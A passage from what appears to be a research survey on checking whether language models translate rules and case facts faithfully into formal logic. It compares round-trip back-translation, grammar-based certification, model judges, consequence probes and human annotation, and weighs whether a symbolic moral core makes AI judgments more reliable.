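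Under guided repair, about 31% of the rules that failed the solver's test had drifted, compared with 15% of those that passed. Drift was more common among failing rules with both models and on both sets of rules, by a factor of 1.45 to 2.52. This difference existed before any repairs (24% against 15%), so the repairs didn't create it. Across all the repair methods, about 16% of passing results still showed drift.

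BART-large makes mistakes of its own, particularly with texts that share many words, so some of that drift is probably not real. A small human evaluation in the appendix gives more direct evidence. One of the researchers read 25 rules and Claude's formulas for them, without knowing which had passed:

| Result of the round trip | Rules | Faithful | Minor error | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 14 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
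| Failed | 11 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

The passing formulas were faithful more often, but with so few rules the difference could easily be chance. Most of the failing formulas were also faithful, which fits Claude's tendency to attribute failures to T₃. The researcher also marked where the meaning first changed in each of the 11 failures, and agreed with the system on 7.

These figures also show that a check can miss most errors even when nearly everything that passes is correct. Of all Claude's traffic rules, 85% passed. If the same rates held across all of them, about 6% of the rules would have a flawed formula that passed and about 4% a flawed formula that failed, so the check would miss more errors than it caught. The sample is far too small for these estimates to be reliable, but anyone using a round trip should know how many of the errors it catches, as well as how many passing formulas are correct.

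### An exception that disappears

The following example shows how an error can pass. In the home-care core, a separate rule about serious risk outranks the duty of confidentiality. Suppose the care service instead writes the exception into r1 itself:

> If the user asks you to keep something from the daughter, do not tell her, unless there is a serious risk of injury.

A faithful formula, treating the rule as strict, would be:

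(Request ∧ ¬SeriousRisk) → O(¬Tell)

The round trip goes as follows:

| Translation | Output |
|---|---|
| T₁ | φ: Request → O(¬Tell) |
| T₂ | x′: "If the user asks you to keep something from the daughter, you must not tell her." |
| T₃ | φ′: Request → O(¬Tell) |

T₁ drops the exception, and T₂ and T₃ then translate without error. The two formulas are identical, so the rule passes, and the diagnosis doesn't run because it runs only when the formulas differ. Without the exception, the core derives a duty to keep quiet when the older person falls twice in a week and asks for secrecy.

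A solver could have found the error by comparing φ with the faithful formula. It would have returned a case with a request, a serious risk and no duty of silence, which the faithful formula allows and φ rules out. But a round trip gives the solver only φ and a formula derived from φ.

Better language models would not fix this. If T₂ and T₃ are perfectly faithful, φ′ will be equivalent to φ whatever φ is, so the check will miss every mistake in T₁, whether an addition or an omission. Wang and colleagues found that models formalizing contracts added assumptions that were not in the text, and an accurate back-translation would restate them. Back-translation can also remove ambiguity. If T₁ interprets "You may not share every record" as a total ban, T₂ can write "You may not share any record", which T₃ can easily formalize.

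Passing the round-trip check is still some evidence that φ is faithful. A rule that confuses the model once is likely to confuse it again, and a convoluted formula is hard to put into clear English, so errors in T₁ probably tend to occur with errors in T₂ or T₃. The drift results suggest some such connection. Its strength will vary with the model and the type of error. When Clark and Katz made small changes to correct formulas and ran the check on them with small open models, it rejected only 22% of the altered formulas on one benchmark and 16% on another.

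Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that a translation can pass the check despite dropping a condition, and they call agreement between the formulas necessary but not sufficient. Agreement isn't strictly necessary either, since a faithful φ can fail the check because of a mistake in a later step, as their human evaluation suggests.

### Comparing the two texts

The missing exception is easy to see in English because the care service's rule contains "unless there is a serious risk of injury" and x′ doesn't. Comparing x with x′ can therefore catch errors that comparing φ with φ′ can't.

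The drift measure above makes this comparison, but it might not count a lost exception as drift. A rule without its exception is stricter than the original, and Amrollahi and colleagues put stricter back-translations in a separate category, which they don't count as drift. They had a good reason to do this, because back-translations tend to repeat the schema's predicate names, which makes them wordy, and BART-large often misclassifies the extra words as extra requirements.

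A more capable model can make the comparison instead. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested this on specifications of computer programs and on mathematical theorems. One model translates the formal statement into English without seeing the original requirement, and another compares that translation with the requirement. In one case, the requirement was to remove the first element of a list, but the formal version removed the last. The back-translation described removing the last element, which made the mistake obvious.

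The check works better when the first model doesn't see the requirement, because a model that has seen it may describe the requirement instead of what the formula means. When Amster and colleagues showed it the requirement, the share of bad formalizations that the system caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points.

They compared the method with a single call to a model that saw both the requirement and the formal statement and had the same guidance about what to look for. They scored each approach by averaging the share of good formalizations it accepted and the share of bad ones it rejected. Translating back raised the score by 4.2 to 6.0 points, mostly because the system rejected fewer good formalizations. In a variant where the judge also saw the formal statement, weaker judges gained much more, but the strongest, Gemini 3.7 Flash, gained almost nothing over a single call with the same guidance.

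In an earlier comparison, *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found that back-translation did worse than two other ways of checking formal versions of Chinese university entrance exam problems. Back-translation had an F1 of 0.65, while asking a model directly whether the formal version was right had an F1 of 0.85. The best method, at 0.92, split each problem into its premises and conclusions and checked them one at a time. This method would suit rules with exceptions, because it would check each exception separately.

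Back-translation also lets people who can't read logic check the translation, an advantage these scores don't measure. A care home manager, for example, can read x′ and notice that an exception is missing.

Comparing texts works less well for facts. Suppose the front end translates the message about the falls as Request alone. The back-translation would be something like "The user has asked the assistant not to tell the daughter." This leaves out the falls, "last night" and "I'm fine", and the judge would have to know which of these omissions matter. Giving the judge the core's rules would help, since it could then look for anything in the message that is relevant to their conditions.

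### Rules that resisted repair

With at least one of the two models, 26 of the Texas rules still failed after every method of repair. Amrollahi and colleagues found four recurring patterns among them. The examples from care work in this table are invented:

| Pattern | What goes wrong | Example from care work |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the vocabulary | The schema lacks a predicate, and T₁ and T₃ choose different substitutes | "Treat residents with dignity" |
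| Compound condition | T₁ and T₃ group "and" and "or" differently | "Call the family if the resident consents or is unconscious and in danger" |
| Exception clause | T₂ restates the exception as a positive rule, and T₃ inverts its meaning | "Confidentiality does not apply in an emergency" |
| Conditional threshold | The translations lose the link between a number and what it depends on | "Report two falls a week, or one if the resident is over 85" |

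Exceptions are very common in moral rules. Gaps in the vocabulary are also very common, because moral rules often use thick terms such as "cruel". Compound conditions are probably less common, because people tend to state moral rules briefly. Moral rules outside institutional policies rarely contain exact numbers, but some do make one quantity depend on another. Many people think, for example, that the more harm an action could do, the surer one should be before taking it.

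A designer can at least see these failures and send the rules to a person. Losing the exception about serious risk was more dangerous because it didn't cause a failure.

Moral rules also depend on one another, but Amrollahi and colleagues formalized each rule separately. In the original home-care core, the ranking r2 > r1 expresses the exception, and a round trip on each rule alone would not check it. Checking the ranking would require translating both rules together and using a different test of equivalence, because the solver's test is for ordinary formulas, not defeasible rules. For a small schema, a program could run both versions of the rules on every combination of facts and compare the verdicts and the reasons for them.

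Amrollahi and colleagues tested only statutes and don't claim that the method works on other kinds of text. Nobody appears to have published a round-trip test on moral text. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, the solver checked whether the encoded duties conflicted, not whether they matched the novel. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), which covers a closely related subject, used Gemini-driven agents and human annotators to translate language models' moral answers into modal logic, a family of logics that includes deontic logic, and then looked for contradictions between the answers. A mistranslation there could make a consistent model look inconsistent, so checking the translations would be valuable.

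A first test on moral rules could be small. Researchers could take a care home's guidelines, have people write faithful formulas for them, and delete one exception from each formula. They could then send the damaged formulas through T₂ and T₃ and count how many the solver's comparison rejects. For the formulas it doesn't reject, readers could compare the back-translations with the guidelines to see how many of the errors they can catch.

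## Checking a translation against an independent standard

A round-trip check can miss a lost exception because it compares a formula only with text and formulas derived from that formula. Catching such errors requires a standard that the translating model did not produce. Researchers have taken such standards from grammars, lists of expected consequences, expert-approved formulas and the judgments of other language models. They designed most of these checks for mathematics, software or logic exercises, and only some would work on moral text.

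### Readings derived from a grammar

FOL-Proof, the system built by Clark and Katz, takes its standard from the English Resource Grammar, a large hand-written grammar of English. Given a sentence and a language model's formula for it, the system works as follows:

1. It checks that the formula is well-formed.
2. A parser applies the grammar to the sentence. Where words like "every" and "a" could combine in more than one order, another program lists the possible orders.
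3. A fixed procedure called the adapter turns each resulting reading into a formula.
4. The system matches up predicate names, so that Saw and see count as the same predicate.
5. The solver Z3 tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of the adapter's formulas.

When a sentence such as "Every student saw a teacher" has several admissible readings, the adapter produces a formula for each, and FOL-Proof accepts a formula equivalent to any of them. No language model takes part in the decision, although one helped write the adapter's conventions for each kind of text, such as whether "the cat" names an individual or a class. Clark and Katz tested these conventions and then kept them fixed.

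The system can return four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Certified | The formula is equivalent to at least one of the readings |
| Not derivable | The search was complete, and the formula matches no reading that the adapter can convert |
| Abstain | The system could not settle the question, for example because the sentence had too many readings |
| Invalid candidate | The formula is not well-formed |

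Abstaining prevents the system from rejecting a correct formula just because time ran out. By default, the system considers at most 20 parses and 120 readings, though a long sentence can have thousands of parses. It can still wrongly reject a formula that matches a reading the adapter can't convert, because it skips those readings.

#### Accuracy and coverage

Clark and Katz tested FOL-Proof on three existing collections of logic exercises in simple English (ProofWriter, RuleTaker and PrOntoQA) and on a new one, LongFaithCheck, which pairs 2,000 longer sentences with formulas. Half the formulas are correct and half contain one deliberate error. FOL-Proof classified all 2,000 correctly. The best language model judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the faulty ones.

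They also had three small language models translate sentences from all four collections and compared each check's verdicts with reference formulas. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct translations accepted and the share of incorrect ones rejected. A check that accepted everything would score 50%.

| Check | LongFaithCheck | PrOntoQA | RuleTaker | ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
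| FOL-Proof | 99.8% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Best model judge | 53.4% | 73.4% | 61.0% | 65.1% |
| Best round trip comparing formulas | 58.3% | 72.2% | 70.4% | 86.0% |
| Best round trip comparing texts clause by clause | 63.9% | 71.1% | 81.9% | 83.3% |

The competing checks all used the same three small models, so the table provides little evidence of how frontier models would do. The ProofWriter column also covers only 4,602 of that collection's 8,049 sentences, chosen because the adapter supports their English. When Clark and Katz ran FOL-Proof on the reference formulas for all 8,049, it accepted 78% and abstained on the rest.

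FOL-Proof accepts few wrong translations, and all 42 that it accepted on PrOntoQA involved sentences of the form "As are not B". Most people take this to mean that no A is B, but the grammar also allows "not all As are B". A care home's rule that "medical records are not public" has the same form, so FOL-Proof could accept a formula that means only that some record is not public. A certificate shows that the grammar allows a reading, not that a competent speaker would intend it.

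Low coverage does more harm when a conclusion depends on several premises. Clark and Katz passed the translations to a symbolic reasoner that answered a question only if FOL-Proof had certified the question and every premise. All its answers were correct, but it answered only 26% of the questions in ProofWriter, 57% in PrOntoQA and 70% in RuleTaker. When certificates weren't required, it could answer 90% of the ProofWriter questions, and 85% of those answers were correct. A care home could accept many abstentions when translating its guidelines, since a person can deal with each one once, but it could not accept as many when translating every message a resident sends.

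#### Repairing rejected formulas

Clark and Katz gave a language model up to three attempts to repair each of 500 rejected formulas from LongFaithCheck. When told only that its formula was wrong, the model produced a certified one in 4.8% of cases. A short diagnosis of the error raised the rate to 22.8%. Showing the model complete formulas for the readings closest to its own attempt raised it to 62.6%, and adding counter-models did not help further.

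The prompt contained formulas that would pass, so the 62.6% is not a good measure of the model's ability to correct itself. Choosing the closest readings is also risky when a sentence is ambiguous, because the reading nearest to a mistaken formula may not be the one the writer intended, and FOL-Proof would still certify it.

#### Why it can't check the message about the falls

FOL-Proof can't yet handle moral rules, because its adapter excludes words like "must" and "may" and its formulas have no deontic operators. If it were extended to include them, the hospital rule "You may not share every record" would suit the method well, since the rule's readings differ in how "may", "not" and "every" combine.

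The atoms are a harder problem. FOL-Proof matches predicates to the words of the sentence and makes no general attempt to recognize synonyms. From "I fell again last night" it might derive a formula about falling, but it could not derive SeriousRisk. The step from two falls to a serious risk depends on knowledge about older people and a judgment about what counts as serious, which a grammar can't supply.

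### Other language models as judges

A language model can make that judgment, so it could check atoms that a grammar can't. But the check is independent only to the extent that the model makes different mistakes from the translator.

In *SHADOWBENCH*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well a panel of three strong models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, could judge whether formal versions of postgraduate and research-level mathematics were faithful. Each model judged every statement three times, and the majority of the nine votes decided. Human experts considered 17.8% of the statements faithful. The panel accepted only 9.3% of those, and most of the statements it accepted were unfaithful. It agreed with the experts 78.5% of the time, while a judge that rejected everything would have agreed 82.2% of the time.

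The panel did better on shorter, undergraduate-level statements, where it accepted 89% of the faithful ones. But it agreed with the experts on these statements only 80% of the time, no more often than a judge that accepted everything would have.

Judges can still help decide what people should review first. When Brunello and colleagues audited the FOLIO and MALLS datasets, they had Gemma 4 31B mark each formula as correct, incorrect or doubtful and propose corrections. They then simulated a perfect reviewer who checked the doubtful formulas first, then those marked incorrect. The reviewer had to inspect only about 20% of FOLIO and 5% of MALLS to bring each dataset to 90% accuracy. Reviewing the original formulas in random order would have meant inspecting 76%.

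Care home guidelines are closer to these short sentences than to research mathematics, so a judge could probably sort them usefully. The tests covered logical and mathematical translations, so they don't show whether a judge could assess "serious" or "cruel" well.

### Testing what follows from a formula

Another kind of check tests a formula's consequences. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) does this with test statements called probes. A language model reads the original text, writes the probes and predicts how each should relate to a correct formula. A prover then tests these predictions on the actual formula. It checks both what the formula entails and what entails the formula, because a formula that is too strong entails everything the correct one does.

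Probes can reveal the lost exception that the round trip did not. The care service's rule required the assistant to keep the user's secrets from the daughter "unless there is a serious risk of injury", but the faulty formula, Request → O(¬Tell), omitted that exception.

| Probe | Follows from the rule? | Follows from the faulty formula? |
|---|---|---|
| If the user asks for secrecy and there is no serious risk, the assistant must not tell the daughter | Yes | Yes |
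| If the user asks for secrecy and there is a serious risk, the assistant must not tell the daughter | No | Yes |

The mismatch over serious risk exposes the error, but only if the model writes a probe about serious risk. To make this more likely, Mohammad and Sheikh use a program to alter the original statement in a known way, for example by dropping a condition. The language model then writes probes that are true of one version and not the other.

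#### What a pass guarantees

Passing a finite set of probes does not prove that a formula is faithful. Mohammad and Sheikh instead calculate how likely the probes are to catch an error. Suppose each probe independently has a chance of at least α of exposing it. The chance that k probes all miss it is then at most (1 − α)ᵏ, which is no more than e^(−αk). To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

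k ≥ (1/α) ln(1/δ)

The hardest errors in the benchmark gave a mathematical object the wrong type. The estimated chance that one probe catches such an error (α) is 0.31, so eight probes should catch about 95% of them. In the experiment, the system had a budget of 32 probes for four kinds of error, or eight for each if split evenly, but it caught only 66% of the type errors.

The assumptions behind the calculation were evidently too optimistic. The same language model writes all the probes, so they probably share blind spots. The prover also fails to find some proofs in time, and the system allows a few failed probes before it rejects a formula.

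The benchmark has over 2,100 pairs of mathematical statements and formal versions, many of them with a deliberate error of a known kind. With the false alarm rate held at about 3%, probes caught 89.6% of the faulty versions, compared with 63.3% for a language model judge and 58.9% for back-translation. On 384 formal versions written by a language model, the probes agreed with the experts almost as well as two experts agreed with each other.

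#### A complete set of consequences

Han and colleagues avoid the uncertainty by using a set of consequences that together entail the intended statement. Suppose a care home has the rule "Tell the family about every fall and every change of medication." Its two parts are:

- Fall → O(Tell)
- NewMedication → O(Tell)

Suppose the intended rule says what staff must report, with one part about falls and one about medication. A formula translating this rule passes if it entails both parts and the parts together entail it, which makes it equivalent to the rule. A formula that covers only falls fails because it doesn't entail the part about medication. A formula that covers both but also requires staff to report every visitor fails because the two parts don't entail it.

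On the advanced mathematics problems, this test's results matched the experts' judgments 98.8% of the time. The test also showed that a well-formed formula is weak evidence of a faithful translation. The best system that Han and colleagues tested produced statements and proofs that the proof checker Lean accepted for 61.8% of the problems, but only 11.2% of them passed the test.

The method requires a correct formula in advance, because without one nobody can verify that the set of consequences is complete. A language model drafted the sets and experts reviewed them, which took about ten minutes per problem on average. That effort would be worthwhile for a guideline or a benchmark, but the method doesn't work for a message that has just arrived.

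### When equivalence proves too much

Two formulas can be equivalent relative to some background assumptions even if they are about entirely different things. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". Lean's mathematical library contains proofs of both, so a prover that may use the library can "derive" either statement from the other by proving it directly, without using the first. In general, if the library proves P and Q, it also proves P ↔ Q. A stronger prover can prove more statements outright, so it will accept more false matches.

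Li and colleagues tested this with 104 pairs of statements they had judged not equivalent in meaning. GPT-5.6 Sol proved that each statement implied the other for 43 of the pairs with one of their four prompts and for 45 with another. Consequence tests that use a library have the same weakness, because a probe that follows from the library alone will follow whatever formula is being tested.

SemantEq restricts how a proof may get from one statement to the other. The proof may rearrange the logic, rewrite terms using the library's equations and equivalences, change variables, or weaken a statement, for instance by dropping part of an "and". A program then checks that the finished proof uses the starting statement. This audit rejected all 104 false matches, and with the best prompt it accepted 330 of 407 genuine ones. SemantEq still needs a trusted reference formula, and a translation that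 repeats an error in the reference will pass.

#### The same danger in a moral core

In a moral reasoner, the core's own rules could play the role of the library. Suppose a core contains these strict rules:

- SeriousRisk → O(Tell)
- Fall → O(CallDoctor)

The care service rewords its guideline as "Let the daughter know about any serious risk", and the front end mistranslates this as Fall → O(CallDoctor). The system checks the translation against the trusted formula SeriousRisk → O(Tell), with a solver that has access to the core's rules. Both formulas follow from those rules, so the solver finds them equivalent and the check accepts the mistranslation. The check will accept more such mistakes when the core has more rules.

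A core with contradictory rules, such as the KD version of Chisholm's puzzle, can prove every formula, so it would certify any translation of any sentence.

A sensible compromise is to let the comparison use the core's definitions but not its duties or permissions. Excluding all background assumptions would reject some faithful translations, such as one that writes "my daughter's son" as Grandson. But some definitions also carry moral weight. If the core defines SeriousRisk as two falls in seven days, the solver will treat the term and its definition as interchangeable, and the check will not show that someone chose that cutoff.

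### Sampling several translations and filtering them

The system by Liu and colleagues that asks users about cases where two formulas differ, called Monty, first has to find two plausible formulas. It translates statements about computer programs. A language model writes five candidate translations, and Monty tests them in two ways:

- It runs the program on automatically generated inputs to see whether each candidate holds.
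- A language model puts each candidate back into English and compares it with the original clause by clause, giving a score from −1 to 1. Monty discards candidates whose average score is below 0.6.

Monty then keeps the best candidate that the program satisfies and the best one that the program violates. If Monty has both, the user chooses between them.

Keeping a candidate that the program violates is important because the original statement may be false. A filter that kept only true candidates would quietly correct it. Language models seem to correct false statements even without a filter. GPT-oss got its first translation right for 85% of the 416 statements in the main dataset, but for only 55% of 66 deliberately wrong or misleading ones. A model with this tendency might also soften an unjust rule, such as a ban on visitors for residents who complain.

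Filtering makes the translations more reliable mainly by withholding bad ones. On the main dataset, 75.0% of the first translations by Qwen2.5-Coder, a fairly small model, were correct. With the same model, 91.6% of the translations Monty returned were correct, but the number of correct translations rose only from 312 to 315. Stronger models gained less. On a sample of 96 statements, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 95.6% for GPT-5.5 and from 90.6% to 92.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

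Running the program is the most independent part of Monty, but moral text has no program to run. A few agreed verdicts could partly replace that step. For example, if a hospital decided that a nurse may send a particular record to a specialist, the system could discard any formula that forbids this. The verdicts would have to come from uncontroversial cases. If a system chose translations because they gave the expected answer in a disputed case, it would have the same problem as a repair loop that adds whatever premise completes the proof.

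### Paired cases that differ in one fact

A solver can show that two rules are equivalent, but not that the front end was right to apply SeriousRisk to a particular person. Researchers could test this with pairs of messages that differ in one morally relevant fact. They would have the front end translate both messages and check that only the corresponding atom changes. They should also include changes that make no moral difference. Here are some possible changes to the message about the falls:

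| Change to the message | Expected change in the atoms |
|---|---|
| Remove "Please don't tell my daughter" | Request disappears |
| Replace the two falls with two dropped cups | SeriousRisk disappears |
| Add that it rained all night | None |
| Replace "I'm fine" with "I'm all right" | None |

Clark and Katz already test checkers by making a single change to a correct formula, as do Mohammad and Sheikh. Paired cases would test the translator by making a single change to the text instead.

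A front end should get credit only if it translates both messages in a pair correctly. Otherwise, one that always produced SeriousRisk would get credit for every message that describes a serious risk. People also have to label at least one message in each pair, because a front end that wrongly reported a lie in both messages would still produce the expected difference between their atoms.

It is also hard to change one fact without changing others. Moving a fall from the bedroom to the top of the stairs makes the fall more dangerous but also suggests that the person is fit enough to climb stairs. Someone who doesn't know which fact the writer meant to change should read each pair and list the differences.

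For a vague predicate, a series of messages would be more informative than a pair. Researchers could write ten messages that range from a stumble on a rug to a broken hip and see where the front end starts to produce SeriousRisk. They could then repeat the series with a gloomy story before each message to see whether that point moves.

### Formalization by several people

People must label such cases, and ideally several would translate each text without seeing the model's answer or one another's. Reviewers who see a formula first may simply approve it, as happened with the three faulty Wolfram translations that passed human review.

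Published reference formulas are often wrong. Brunello and colleagues found errors in the formulas for 42.5% of the FOLIO items and 42% of the MALLS items they inspected. Some FOLIO items are stories of about six sentences, and a mistake in any sentence counts against the whole story. Correcting the references raised Gemma 4 31B's measured accuracy from 50.9% to 74.2% on FOLIO and from 66% to 86% on MALLS, because many of the model's apparent mistakes were errors in the references.

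Li and colleagues similarly reviewed 471 pairs from a dataset of mathematical statements that people had labeled as equivalent, and changed 102 of the labels. Some labels changed because the review asked whether a formula was equivalent to the reference, a stricter question than the original one of whether it was faithful to the informal text. Most of the changes were also prompted by their own tools failing to certify a pair, so the review was not fully independent of the method they were testing.

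People agree fairly well about short logical sentences. In the audit by Brunello and colleagues, the two reviewers initially disagreed on 9.1% of FOLIO cases and 7% of MALLS cases about whether the formula was correct. However, they were judging existing formulas, which is easier than writing new ones.

Agreement about legal meaning can be far lower. For *JUDGEBERT* (2025), people judged whether simplified legal texts had kept their legal meaning, and they agreed only 26% of the time. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. These texts were simplified into plain language rather than translated into logic, but the coders who formalized the Australian Copyright Act also disagreed often.

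One way to resolve such disagreements is to defer to an expert. *ANNOTARES* (2026) is a dataset of 439 sentences from German statutes, annotated for logical structure. One expert annotated the whole dataset and other people annotated parts of it. When they settled the remaining disputes, the final label followed the expert in 12.7% of instances and the other annotator in 2.9%. Deferring to an expert gives consistent labels, but for moral text it would make one person's moral judgment the standard for everyone.

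Disagreements about moral facts also have different causes. Suppose five people translate the message about the falls and only three include the atom SeriousRisk. One of the other two may have overlooked the words "the second time this week" and would add the atom on rereading the message. The other may think that falls without an injury are a normal part of old age, and would still leave the atom out after a long discussion.

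A benchmark should correct annotators' oversights but record their lasting disagreements. Annotators could translate separately, discuss their differences, and then keep every answer that someone still defends. A front end could then answer "unknown" on a contested atom without losing points. The benchmark should also report how often the annotators agreed before the discussion. If they agreed on 80% of the atoms and a model matches one annotator's answers 95% of the time, the model may have learned that annotator's habits, including the mistakes.

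## Whether separating reasoning from language makes moral judgments more reliable

A language model can answer a moral question on its own, so a symbolic core and all the work of checking translations are worthwhile only if they improve on that. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. The core derives only what follows from its input.
2. The input faithfully represents the case and the moral rules.
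3. The explanation keeps the core's reasons.
4. When the input or the explanation is unfaithful, somebody notices.

The conclusion is that the user receives the judgment of the stated moral rules. The first three premises would be enough to establish this if translation never failed. Because translation sometimes fails, the realistic conclusion is only that the user receives either that judgment or a warning that something went wrong. Neither conclusion implies that the judgment is morally right, since the stated rules could be bad.

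The premise about the core is the most secure. A prover without bugs derives only what follows from its input, though its results can still mislead people if the logic suits the rules badly, as Chisholm's puzzle showed for KD. The premise about explanations can also be met, because a program can print the verdict directly and give the reasons by filling in sentence templates.

Translating the input faithfully is much harder, as the errors in translated rules and facts show. No one can count on noticing these errors, because a round-trip check can pass a rule that has lost its exception, and users may not report a missing atom.

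Jahn and colleagues give two further reasons to separate moral reasoning from the rest of an agent. Norms that a model has absorbed only implicitly tend to fail in unfamiliar situations, and engineers who want to verify such a model have to test all of it at once. They can test a separate moral module on its own. This is an advantage, but testing the module's reasoning doesn't show whether it read the patient's message correctly.

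### Where the moral judgment goes

A critic can accept that the core reasons perfectly and still think it does the easy part. Almost everyone agrees that people shouldn't be cruel or put others at serious risk for no good reason, but they disagree about whether a particular act was cruel or a particular risk was serious. If the language model in the front end decides those questions, it has made the hard moral judgment and the core adds one trivial step.

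The judgment may also be harder to notice in a proof than in an ordinary chatbot's answer, which would usually include a reason for calling the night nurse cruel. A proof that begins with Cruel(nurse) contains no reason for that premise, and its formal appearance may lead the user to trust it more.

In GRACE, this kind of classification happens both when the Moral Module interprets a message and when the Guard checks a proposed act. Suppose the therapy assistant is allowed to report the risk of self-harm and proposes to phone the patient's estranged brother. Whether that call counts as reporting the risk is partly a moral question, which the rule about reporting doesn't settle.

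The best reply is that the hard judgment becomes a set of small claims that people can inspect and contest one by one. If the home-care assistant says it must tell the daughter because there is a serious risk, the user can answer that both falls were over the same loose rug, which has since been thrown away. The user is then challenging one atom without disputing the rules. Someone who receives only a verdict has to guess what it depended on.

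This reply works only if the atoms are narrower claims than the verdict. One test is whether two people who disagree about the verdict could still agree about the atom. People who disagree about telling the daughter could agree that the user fell twice and asked for secrecy. They would not agree about an atom like Unjustified(telling), and SeriousRisk falls in between. People also can't contest a claim that isn't on the list, so the reply is stronger for a front end that gives an explicit answer for every predicate in the schema. A nurse can then object to a "no" for SeriousRisk.

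There is some evidence that breaking a judgment into small claims makes errors easier to find, and some that it can introduce new ones. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Oh, Stern and colleagues, 2026) splits content moderation policies into clauses and has a language model judge each one separately. The model repeatedly misjudged the clause about whether a message targets people by gender, so a designer could find that clause and reword it. An overall verdict would have hidden the source of the problem. But on some legal tasks, the model misjudged individual clauses in cases it had answered correctly when it considered the whole text.

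### How small errors add up

Suppose a case needs eight atoms, and the front end gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all eight are right is

0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85

In about 15% of cases, then, the core reasons about a situation that differs from the real one in at least one respect. To get all eight atoms right 95% of the time, the front end would need to get each one right 99.4% of the time.

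The rate of wrong verdicts may be much lower, because many errors don't change the verdict. In the home-care case, the duty to tell the daughter remains if Request is lost but not if SeriousRisk is lost. If the other six atoms don't matter either, the verdict is right 98% of the time. The explanation will be wrong more often, since losing Request changes the reasons.

Oh and colleagues found this pattern in one of their moderation policies. A message breaks the policy if it is about a group defined by at least one of seven characteristics and does at least one of five kinds of harm. If a message attacks people for their nationality, wrongly marking gender as well doesn't change the result. Most messages had at least one misjudged clause, but many such mistakes can't affect the result.

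With other rules, a single mistake is more likely to change the verdict. If a duty has eight exceptions and none applies, a mistake about any one of them would excuse the person from the duty, so the verdict would be wrong in all of the 15% of cases that contain a mistake. Moral rules with long lists of exceptions are close to this.

The assumption that errors are independent is also unrealistic. Errors might cluster in certain messages, such as those from people who play down their problems. In the extreme case, all eight atoms are wrong in the same 2% of messages and right in the other 98%. If errors never occur together, all eight are right in only 84% of messages. Clustering therefore increases the share of messages with no errors, but people who play down their problems would bear most of the errors that remain.

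An average can also hide differences in accuracy between atoms. If seven atoms are always right and SeriousRisk is right 84% of the time, the average is still 98%. When the verdict depends on SeriousRisk, it will be wrong in 16% of cases.

Errors can also repeat when the system asks the same question again. If errors were random, taking the majority of three answers would raise each atom's accuracy from 98% to about 99.9%, and all eight would be right about 99% of the time. Oh and colleagues ran each message through one policy 100 times with GPT-4.1 nano, a small model. The model usually judged a clause for a given message correctly every time or incorrectly every time. Voting can't fix these consistent errors, but a designer can find them more easily than random ones.

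### Direct answers compared with programs

These sums don't show whether a language model would do better alone, since it could misread the same facts. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on US tax law, immigration appeals, state housing law and airline baggage policies. Eight models worked on the hardest cases in three ways: answering directly, writing a program in the logic programming language Prolog that contained the relevant rules and facts, and writing such a program after seeing examples.

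The table shows how many of the eight models did better with a program than with a direct answer, and the scores of one strong model, GPT-5.1. Scores are the percentage of correct answers for tax owed and baggage fees, and F1 averaged over the two possible answers for the other tasks.

| Task | Models that did better with a program | Models that did better with a program after examples | GPT-5.1, direct | GPT-5.1, program | GPT-5.1, program after examples |
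|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 15.9 | 44.0 | 33.1 |
| Baggage fees | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 28.4 | 40.2 | 52.3 |
| Whether a claim about tax is correct | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 54.0 | 20.2 | 28.7 |
| Immigration appeals | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 61.4 |
| Housing law | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 18.4 | 41.2 | 46.8 |

Neither approach performs better overall. Each task had only 28 to 80 hard cases, so the margins of error are wide, roughly 8 to 19 points either way for GPT-5.1. The selection of cases may also have favored programs, because the researchers building the benchmark had a language model write a reference program for each case and discarded the case if two attempts failed to produce the right answer.

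The baggage results are the most encouraging for a symbolic core. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6% both when it answered directly and when it wrote a program without examples, but 86% when it wrote a program after seeing examples. Every baggage case uses the same policy, so an example program probably already contains a correct version of many of the rules. The setup is similar to a moral reasoner whose rules people have approved in advance. However, the model saw no examples when it answered directly, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

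The failures mostly came from the translation. Dou and colleagues examined hard cases in which GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 all failed on every attempt. In housing law, over 93% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. For tax owed, 31% to 35% came from the wrong rule and 42% to 52% from wrong facts, such as a person's filing status. Rules approved in advance would remove many of the wrong-rule errors, but the errors from wrong facts would remain.

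Programs did make some failures visible. When a program doesn't run, it produces no answer, so the system can pass the case to a person. A direct answer is more likely to be wrong with no sign of an error. But many of the faulty programs ran normally and returned a wrong answer.

#### A model with tools and no core

Two months later, several of the same researchers tested another alternative in *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj et al., 2026). They put the rules in a file and let models search it with ordinary computer commands and run calculations in Python. The models still did the legal reasoning themselves, so this setup has no symbolic core.

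With the more elaborate of the two main agent programs they tested, GPT-5.2 rose from 30% to 60% on tax owed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 36% to 54%. Weaker models' scores often fell, with Qwen3.5-35B dropping from 34% to 11%. The researchers conclude that the tools help frontier models and hurt open ones, but the largest open Qwen3.5 model rose from 53% to 77%. Some of the losses occurred because each attempt had a ten-minute limit and timeouts counted as wrong answers. The open models ran out of time in about a quarter of their attempts with this program.

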